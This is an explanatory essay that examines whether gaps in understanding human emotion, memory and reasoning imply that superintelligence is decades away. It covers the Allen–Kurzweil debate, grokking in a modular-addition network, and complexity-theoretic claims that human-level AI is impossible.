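# How Far AI Is from Human Emotion, Memory and Reasoning, and What That Says about When Superintelligence Will Arrive

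## What superintelligence means and the two arguments about its timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He had already raised the question of timing in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and people still disagree about the answer by decades. Some AI researchers expect such a machine within a few years. Those who expect a long wait often give two reasons. The first is that nobody yet knows how the brain produces emotion, memory and reasoning, so nobody can build a machine that has them. The second, more modest reason is that beating people at analytical work such as chess and mathematics does not show that computers are close to beating them at everything.

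The two reasons sound alike, and the same person often gives both. They support very different conclusions, and seeing why takes a few definitions.

### Superintelligence, AGI and narrow superiority

The key words in Bostrom's definition are "virtually all". AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is not a superintelligence because it can only play Go. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein more accurately than the most capable scientists can, but it is also too narrow to qualify. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude both. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outdo that group on virtually any task, in perhaps a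 tenth of the time. This standard is higher than Bostrom's, so a forecaster who adopts it will tend to give a later date.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, such as on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of new long-term memories, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old by now, but GPT-5's uneven results are still instructive. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives a less formal picture of AGI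 as a single system that could win strategy games, diagnose diseases, analyse poetry and contribute to computer science.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so a machine that matched it should not be called general either. It proposes speed of adaptation to new tasks as a better measure. The objection to the word "general" is fair, but it matters less for superintelligence, which Bostrom defined by comparison with people.

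Narrow superiority is performance above the best humans in some tasks but not all. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached it in 1997, when it defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, and pocket calculators reached it earlier. Under one popular rating scheme, a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone, so AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. Today's large models are harder to place. Genewein and colleagues call them "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", so "narrow" now covers everything from a program that plays one board game to a system that does much, but not all, professional work.

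### Language models and agents

The AI systems in the present dispute are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The model takes in text as numbers and calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

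Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training means running a passage of text through the network, comparing its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network comes to contain rules of grammar and facts of chemistry because they help with prediction, although nobody writes them into it. So engineers design the training procedure, but they may not understand the resulting mechanism at all.

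That first stage is pre-training. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a sum or a piece of code. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. During ordinary use the weights usually stay fixed. Besides the weights, a model can draw on its context window, which is the text and other data it can take into account at one time.

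An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a web page or run a program. The software carries out the instruction and puts the result into the context window, and the model uses that result to produce the next instruction. This repeats until the agent completes or abandons the task. Agents can now do fairly large jobs this way. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

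### Three things "replicate" can mean

Suppose a man writes to a friend that his mother died last night. The friend understands the news, feels a pang of sadness, and writes back. What would a machine need to do the same?

The least demanding reading, functional replication, requires the machine to do what the friend does, by whatever means. There is good evidence that AI has achieved this for one part of the task. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read accounts of personal experiences and compared replies from AI with replies from humans. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and even when the readers knew which replies came from a machine. But the raters were onlookers judging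 written replies, and a friend also turns up at the funeral and remembers the date a year later. The finding stated in the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* is a further complication. If part of what comforts a grieving man is that another person chose to spend time on him, a well-worded text from a machine does only some of what the friend does.

Mechanistic replication means doing something the way the brain does it. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced grief, fear and care to the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain. If Panksepp was right, the friend's response begins in tissue and body chemistry that have no counterpart in a language model, and the model fails the mechanistic test however good its reply. Machines have often matched or exceeded human results without working the way the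 brain does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many superhuman systems for board games and protein structure appear to use methods that "differ substantially from those used by humans".

Phenomenal replication means having the experience that goes with a capacity. A machine could write a perfect letter of condolence without feeling anything, so the quality of the letter does not settle whether the machine felt something. People can also have the feeling without the capacity. A friend who is stricken by the news may feel sorrow in the human way but fail to console anyone because he says exactly the wrong thing.

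### The mapping argument

The first of the two reasons for expecting a long wait is the mapping argument, so called because it makes progress in AI depend on a map of the mind. Its premises are these:

1. Nobody can build the capacities behind human thought until somebody knows their mechanisms.
2. Nobody will know those mechanisms for decades.
3. Superintelligence needs those capacities.

Therefore superintelligence is decades away.

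The conclusion follows only if "capacities" means the same thing throughout the argument, and it is easy to switch between the three senses above by mistake.

On a mechanistic reading, "memory" means memory as brain tissue produces it. It is then fairly easy to accept that we must understand memory before we can build it, though someone might copy a brain in fine detail without understanding it. It is harder to accept that superintelligence needs these capacities in the form the brain has them. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that guides Genewein and colleagues, also concerns performance. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Neither definition refers to how the system works inside, so neither requires it to remember the way a brain does.

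On a functional reading, a superintelligence surely has to do most of what human memory, reasoning and emotional understanding do. It could hardly outperform a skilled negotiator, for example, without being able to tell what the other side wants and fears. But the mapping argument then depends on the claim that nobody can build a machine that does these things without first finding out how the brain does them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without its engineers needing to know how his brain chose its moves. A defender of the mapping argument can reply that chess was a special case and that emotion or memory is different. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

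On the phenomenal reading, we may well need a better science of the mind before we can build a machine that feels fear, since nobody knows what that would take. But the argument still lacks a reason why a machine would have to feel fear to outperform creatures that do.

Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from mixing the readings. The claim "you can't build it until you understand it" seems obvious if "it" means the brain's own machinery, while "superintelligence needs memory and emotional understanding" seems obvious if those terms refer to performance. Because the two claims are about different things, they don't together imply a date for superintelligence.

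The best-known version is by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, who argued in 2011 against human-level AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they also considered routes that do not depend on brain science. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, the science journalist John Horgan bases his argument on neuroscientists' failure to find the rules that turn the firing of neurons into perception and memory. He quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel on how brains make minds: "No one has the foggiest notion." But Horgan is mainly arguing against the hope of uploading human minds into computers. Copying a particular person's mind plausibly does require that person's mechanisms, so his argument is stronger there than against AI in general. More recently, Gizmodo's *‘I Don’t Use AI Much’*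 reports that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said on CNN in March 2026 that he had seen no sign "that we understand well enough how the brain works" for AI to replace a human being who has emotions and cares about things. He shares the view that we must understand the brain before we can build such AI, but he does not conclude that this will take decades. He gave no date and added that one can't say it will never happen.

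A different and stronger claim often accompanies this one. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too entangled with the body for anyone to reduce it to computation. If that is right, even a complete map of the brain would not help a programmer, and the conclusion should be that computation will never produce superintelligence, rather than that it will take decades. Gardels, in *Human Intelligence Can’t Be Transferred To Machines*, combines the two claims. He writes that we are only beginning to understand the foundations of human intelligence, which suggests a delay, but also that no algorithm divorced from the body can capture them, which suggests that more time would not help.

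### The narrowness argument

The second reason has fewer premises and a smaller conclusion:

1. AI's superiority over people so far lies in analytical tasks.
2. Superiority at analytical tasks does not imply superiority in general.

Therefore AI's superiority so far does not show that superintelligence is near.

"Analytical" here roughly means tasks with explicit rules or an answer someone can check, such as chess, mathematics or programming. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), calls it a fallacy to place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, lists five assumptions that he thinks have no evidence behind them, including that people will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, cited in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines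 Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and a language model to a really great corkscrew.

The claim that AI's superiority lies in analytical tasks describes its record so far, which may change. Much of that record fits the claim. For example, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, among AI's recent results. The compassion ratings fit less well, since comforting a stranger in writing is not an analytical task. AlphaGo alone is enough to establish the further claim that superiority in analytical tasks does not imply superiority in general.

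The narrowness argument removes one reason for thinking superintelligence is near, but it gives no reason for thinking it is far off. A perfect mark in algebra doesn't show whether a pupil will pass history, and a teacher who wants to know should look at her history essays. Anyone who concludes from the narrowness argument that superintelligence is decades away has added a premise, perhaps that the remaining abilities are much harder to build, or that they have to wait for brain science. The second premise is the mapping argument again, and people easily move from one argument to the other. The article that cites Kanwisher's corkscrew, for example, goes on to say that no one is sure how brain regions work together, "let alone how a machine could mimic that".

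People who use the argument often mean that success at analytical tasks is no evidence of general ability, which is a stronger claim than that it does not prove general ability. The stronger claim is true only if such success is just as likely when general superiority is far off as when it is close, and the premises above do not establish this.

So a person can accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence soon, on other grounds. Genewein and colleagues come close to this position. They deny that mastery of single domains amounts to superintelligence and judge current models not general enough, yet they write that AGI may be possible "perhaps within the next decade or less", and that progress may continue well past it. They base this on trends in computing power, investment and the efficiency of algorithms. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a similar position in an interview with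 O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*. He said that computers would already be ahead if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, but that people still had an edge in emotional intelligence. He still expected a functioning artificial brain by 2029, because he thought that both hardware and software were improving exponentially.

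## Must the mind be understood before it can be built?

If the first premise of the mapping argument is false, slow progress in neuroscience is weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, because engineers may build it without first understanding the mind. Allen and Greaves defended the premise in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011.

### Three routes to the software

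Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human abilities around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He based the date on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves's main objection was that faster computers only run existing software faster, and that much smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". The objection appears in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long passages from both sides.

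According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the essay, there are three ways to get such software, and all of them looked unlikely to succeed by 2045. One is to understand the brain in detail. That would require brain science to speed up massively, but Allen and Greaves saw it progressing irregularly, with occasional surprises such as the discovery of how readily the brain rewires itself.

Another approach is to duplicate a brain from scans, but a scan may show how the parts connect without showing how they behave. Fookeer's *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?* recounts Allen and Greaves's comparison to a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone because you also need to know how the parts work together.

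The remaining way is to build something equivalent from scratch, but they pointed out that AI was brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and the best medical diagnosis software could not work out that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance.

All this rests on what they call the complexity brake, the claim that understanding the brain gets harder as scientists learn more about it. A computer chip has billions of identical transistors in regular rows. In the brain, they wrote, evolution and experience have refined every circuit individually, so each closer look reveals more variation and calls for more specialised theories. Progress in understanding the brain should then slow down, but Kurzweil's forecast needs it to speed up. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, suspects that cancer research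 and macroeconomics have the same problem. One of his readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. The objection is fair, since a good theory can make a subject easier and nobody knows whether brain science will get one. AI Impacts makes the more basic complaint that the essay offers no measurements of progress in either field. Without them, arguing that progress is slow and has far to go does not rule out 2045.

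The from-scratch route also seems to conflict with the premise, since engineers who can build an equivalent from scratch shouldn't need a science of the brain. Yet the essay also says that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software", a line reprinted in the online argument map *Existential risk from AI*. The two claims are consistent only if building a mind from scratch also means knowing how it works, as a programmer knows the code she has typed. Allen and Greaves seem to have assumed this, because they applied the complexity brake to AI research too. That was a reasonable view of programming in 2011, but it has aged worse than any other part of the essay, because current language models can explain why a tightrope walker has good balance without a programmer having typed in the rule.

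### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Kurzweil Responds*. He had written his 2005 book to address such criticisms, including the one that software is "stuck in the mud", and he complained that Allen had apparently not read it.

Allen and Greaves said that the Law of Accelerating Returns is not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual technology projects and the overall trend. He argues that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, pressure grows to find the next. This is a decent answer about hardware, where the price of a calculation has followed a long trend. It is much weaker for software, because gases are predictable only in large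 numbers of molecules, and the conceptual breakthroughs that Allen and Greaves had in mind are few.

He had a more direct answer to the complexity brake. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to fit in the genome, which by his count holds only tens of millions of bytes after compression. So the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must consist largely of repeated patterns.

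The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked an earlier version of this argument. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he objects that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for how cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design. The brain develops, he argues, through cell interactions that biologists have barely begun to understand. Kurzweil's view was closer to this than the quarrel suggests. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes a genome that specifies processes, many of them partly random, through which the brain's wiring organises itself as a person encounters the world.

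Myers is right that if the genome is a recipe for growing a brain, its shortness doesn't make it easy to understand, because a short recipe can rely on a great deal of chemistry that nobody has written down. The complexity brake therefore still holds as a claim about neuroscience. But Kurzweil's point still has some force for AI. A fairly compact set of starting instructions and a lot of experience were enough to produce human intelligence, so a builder might look for compact instructions and let the system learn the detail from experience. Kurzweil's argument doesn't show how long that search would take.

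Surprisingly, Kurzweil mostly did not challenge the premise. He said he did not want to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then to use the brain's methods in AI. He therefore accepted that brain science would lead the way and disputed only its speed. Fifteen years later, the most important sentence in his reply looks like one he added almost in passing, that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

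Cannon (2011) challenged the premise directly in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This is only partly right. Someone who copies a brain may not need to know how the whole brain thinks, but she does need to know how its parts behave, as Allen and Greaves had said. How well scientists understand the parts' behavior is a question about brain mapping. The better counterexamples to the premise involve no copying.

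### Evolution and aeroplanes

It is possible in principle to build a mind without understanding it, because natural selection produced human minds with no understanding of how they work. Random mutations changed how nervous systems grew, and the animals that did better left more offspring. After more than 500 million years of this, some of their descendants could do algebra.

In practice, we may still have to understand the mind before we can build one. Evolution searched across a whole planet for an immense time, and no company could run a search on that scale. Kurzweil, in the same piece for Edge, did not expect anyone to set up a giant evolutionary program and wait. Our own existence also does not show that such a search is likely to succeed. Any creature that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere that it did evolve, and this would be true even if the search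 nearly always failed.

So the analogy helps an engineer only if she can search with far less computation than evolution needed. Suppose that she improves a network with a million weights as evolution would, by changing some weights at random and keeping the change if the score goes up. From each trial, she learns only whether the score improved. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, calculates which way to move every weight and how much that would change the score, using only as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. The amount of computation evolution needed is therefore no longer a good reason to think that an engineer's search cannot reach human-level ability. This does not prove that it will, and some theorists say they have proved that it cannot.

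People who reject the premise also often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The comparison suits functional replication well. Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram of a bird isn't enough to simulate one, but people can build aeroplanes without simulating birds.

*Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* finds two weak points in the analogy with flight. First, the Wright brothers did study birds. The AI researcher David Pfau says that they "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew". Second, aircraft designers never aimed at "bird-level" flight, whereas AI companies do aim at human-level intelligence. It doesn't matter that an aeroplane can't land on a twig or feed itself, but if AI has to match people at everything, its differences from them matter more.

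A bigger weakness of the analogy is that aircraft designers needed aerodynamics. The Wrights' early gliders produced less lift than the published figures had led them to expect. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred model wings, and used the results to design their later machines. They flew in 1903, and Ludwig Prandtl worked out his mathematical theory of how a wing produces lift only in the following decade. So the Wrights managed without a full theory of flight, but they knew what to measure. AI developers can measure the error in a model's predictions, but it is less clear that this error matters to intelligence in the way that lift matters to flight.

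### How training produces abilities that nobody designed

Gradient descent turns that error into abilities by repeating three steps.

1. A formula compares the network's prediction with the right answer and gives a single number, the loss. Usually this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The loss is zero if the network was certain and right, and it grows as that probability shrinks.
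2. The training program calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. The full list of these slopes is the gradient.
3. The program moves every weight a small distance downhill: new weight = old weight − (step size × slope).

Engineers choose the network's layout, the training examples, the loss formula and the step size, but none of these specifies a method for solving the task. Later training steps tend to undo a change to the weights that helps with one example and hurts others, while changes that help with many examples add up. The network can therefore end up with a method that no one on the project had thought of.

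Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a network small enough to follow all the way through. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than a full turn of 113, so the answer is 37. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

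There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest as a test. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the test, because it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. It depends on a routine training setting, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Memorised answers take more total weight to store than a general rule does, so the shrinking gradually removes them and leaves the rule.

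Nobody had told the network the rule, and the researchers had to work out from the weights that it was trigonometry.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. At what the researchers call frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns it by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 45 degrees. The network holds the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It combines the angles A and B of the two numbers with formulas from school: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. Since angles wrap round after a full circle, the 113 drops out by itself.
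3. It gives every candidate answer, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The score is highest when the candidate points in the same direction as the sum.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The fourth step is needed because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the neighbours of the right answer also score highly on a single circle. At frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. With all five of the network's frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

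A neat explanation of a network's weights can easily be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies left it no better than chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced its final scores with those from their formula, the loss on the test sums fell to about a fifth of its original value.

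It took three more years to explain why training arrives at this method. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network with 512 units and a clock of 23 hours. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and they proved that the frequency with a head start in size and alignment grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. Each unit alone gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels when the network adds the answers together. Multiplication took longer to decode than addition. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply in a messier way that is harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analyzing the weights with the wrong mathematical tool, and that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people used to do with tables of logarithms.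 On the 113-hour clock, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so the network can multiply them by adding 2 and 3 to get 3⁵. In both cases, researchers had a working network before they could explain it.

Adding on a clock is very different from consoling a friend, but there are signs that the lesson carries over to larger systems. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), researchers have seen similar wave-like patterns inside large language models that do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues also cite a study of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which picked up many human chess concepts during training and reinvented human opening theory. But in both chess and addition, the researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even when they had no idea how the network would find them.

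### What AI took from neuroscience

If we had to understand the mind before we could build one, advances in AI should have followed advances in brain science. Early on, they often did. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes how, in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts presented the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could do simple calculations. Tomaso Poggio told the magazine that they were in a sense describing "the very first artificial neural network". Their paper was the only one John von Neumann cited when he set out the design of the modern computer two years later, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. That essay says neuroscience later gave AI the idea that a network stores information in the strength of its connections,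 as well as reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, an image-recognition design inspired by the brain's visual cortex.

Even then, engineers mostly borrowed general ideas. They could build a network loosely modelled on the visual cortex without anyone knowing how it gives rise to sight, so they needed far less understanding than the premise requires.

The two fields moved further apart in 2017 with the introduction of the transformer. Until then, engineers had mostly used recurrent networks for language, which take in words one at a time and carry an internal state forward, somewhat as a brain does. The transformer takes in all the words together, each tagged with its position. Its central operation, called attention, scores how strongly every word relates to every other. The Transmitter's essay notes that this has little to do with what psychologists mean by attention and would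 be awkward to implement with real neurons. A transformer also has no inner sense of time. For example, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without running code.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that joins the two. Two years later, in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Middlebrooks (2024) quoted the neuroscientist as saying that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Zador's admission carries more weight because it goes against his own cause.

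David Sussillo, who signed the 2022 paper, is a computational neuroscientist with a post at Stanford who has also spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), he discussed how neuroscience and AI became separate and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and in the long term neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI". Panelists at Stanford disagreed about whether brain research will inspire future AI systems, but agreed that AI tools will greatly help brain research. If the panelists are right about the tools, the mapping argument has the order partly backwards, because AI that nobody fully understands may help release the complexity brake.

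### Knowing what is missing

A defender of the premise can concede that building a mind doesn't require understanding it, but still argue that builders without a theory of intelligence may not know what their systems lack or how to measure it. The Wrights could measure lift on a balance, and Nanda and colleagues could check their model against 12,769 known answers, but nobody has a comparable test for intelligence as a whole.

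There are good reasons to take this version seriously. Someone who can inspect every weight in a model may still be unable to say what the model is missing. According to The Transmitter's essay, complete knowledge of ChatGPT's connections has not brought any deep understanding of how it works. Slides from the US National Academies call incomplete theories of how neural networks learn "The Hole at the Bottom of Neuroscience + AI".

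Experts also disagree about what to look for. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, says he thinks the key to the brain is its reward functions, the built-in signals that mark some outcomes as good and others as bad, and that its architecture matters less. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts a newer view of the brain as a general learner with an older view of it as a collection of modules that evolution shaped for separate jobs. Builders who hold the newer view will look for one good learning method, while those who hold the older view should expect to need many separate parts. Neuroscientists have not even settled whether "computing" is the right word for what brains do. Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow were still debating it with the philosopher Luis Favela in The Transmitter's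 *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026).

The small network shows how badly measurement can go wrong without a theory. Anyone who watched only its test score would have seen it fail for thousands of rounds and might well have concluded that it could only memorise, while the trigonometric method was growing in its weights. Nanda and colleagues found two measures that improved steadily before the jump: the loss when they kept only the five key frequencies, and the loss when they removed those frequencies. But they could define these measures only because they had already decoded the method.

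The network learned to add before anyone had the right measure. So the modest version of the premise is not a reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence. It does make progress harder to predict, because an ability may be forming before any test detects it, and a system may do well on every test while still lacking something essential.

Builders without a theory of the mind can also find gaps by testing. Hendrycks and colleagues did not need to know how the brain forms memories to give GPT-5 a zero for storing new ones. But their list of abilities comes from tests designed for people, which rarely cover things that every healthy adult can do. A gap of that sort could stay hidden until a system failed at real work. Once found, it might take one year to close or thirty, and we can't infer which from our ignorance of the brain.

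## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is out of reach

The small network learned to add on a clock without being told how, but many critics doubt that training could produce a whole mind in the same way. They object informally that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or a piece of one) and so can't be doing anything as substantial as thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same reasoning evolution made people "just next-child producers". A simple goal can produce a complicated system. This answers the informal objection, but it doesn't show that data can produce human-level ability, and some critics claim to have proved that it can't.

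An article from Radboud University, where the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest work, compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison is a fair warning to scientists who want to use a language model as a theory of the mind, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. It does little to show that AI can't match people, since a captain with an accurate table can leave harbour safely without a theory of gravity. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) also make a much stronger claim, in effect that nobody could ever compile an accurate table of human behaviour.

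### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. Suppose one method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, another takes 2ⁿ, and a computer does a billion steps a second. At n = 100, the first method takes a thousandth of a second and the second takes about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would barely help, because in the same 40 trillion years the second method would only reach n = 110. A method counts as tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

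For some problems, finding a solution seems much harder than checking one. For example, if a hundred guests must be seated at ten tables with no two enemies together, anyone can check a seating plan quickly, but finding one may take a very long search. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists believe that none does, but nobody has proved it. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the intuitive version is whether we can efficiently compute everything we can efficiently verify.

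A problem can be NP-hard in general even if some versions of it are easy. With only two tables, for example, the host can seat one guest, put all of that guest's enemies at the other table, put their enemies at the first, and continue until everyone has a seat or two enemies end up at the same table.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. They make the job as easy as they can. Each record pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the records contain no errors. Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists.

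They describe each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose choice of behaviour A(s) satisfies:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score that Ingenia would get by picking behaviours at random. If people might do 4 out of 16 possible things, random picking succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to beat that by ε. This margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a score of 25.01% would be enough. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can be just as small.

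Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable. Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which gives the solver a supply of strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that it is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, however, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

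1. Give the method some of the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

All four steps are fast if the learning method is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, they conclude that Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

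They infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single capacities, such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these must also handle an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and quickly join them would have a fast way to build the whole. They say that anyone impressed by AI that already seems human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

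That last reply is hard to reconcile with the low standard they set. A language model that chose the next word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would almost never choose one that a person might have written, and real models do far better. That advantage may vanish as situations become more complex, as a defender could argue, but a theorem about growth doesn't establish the size at which the difficulty begins.

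### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof fails. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that it would work equally well if "AGI" were replaced by image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, yet a neural network learned that task in 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

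He traces the error to an assumption about the data. The informal account describes Ingenia's data as records of what people do, but the proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, yet the proof applies it to Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no contradiction.

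The proof can work if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such source. But then the theorem only implies that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It also no longer sets a minimum for how hard the real task is. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's job easier in several ways, but they may have made it harder by requiring the method to work on data no human would produce.

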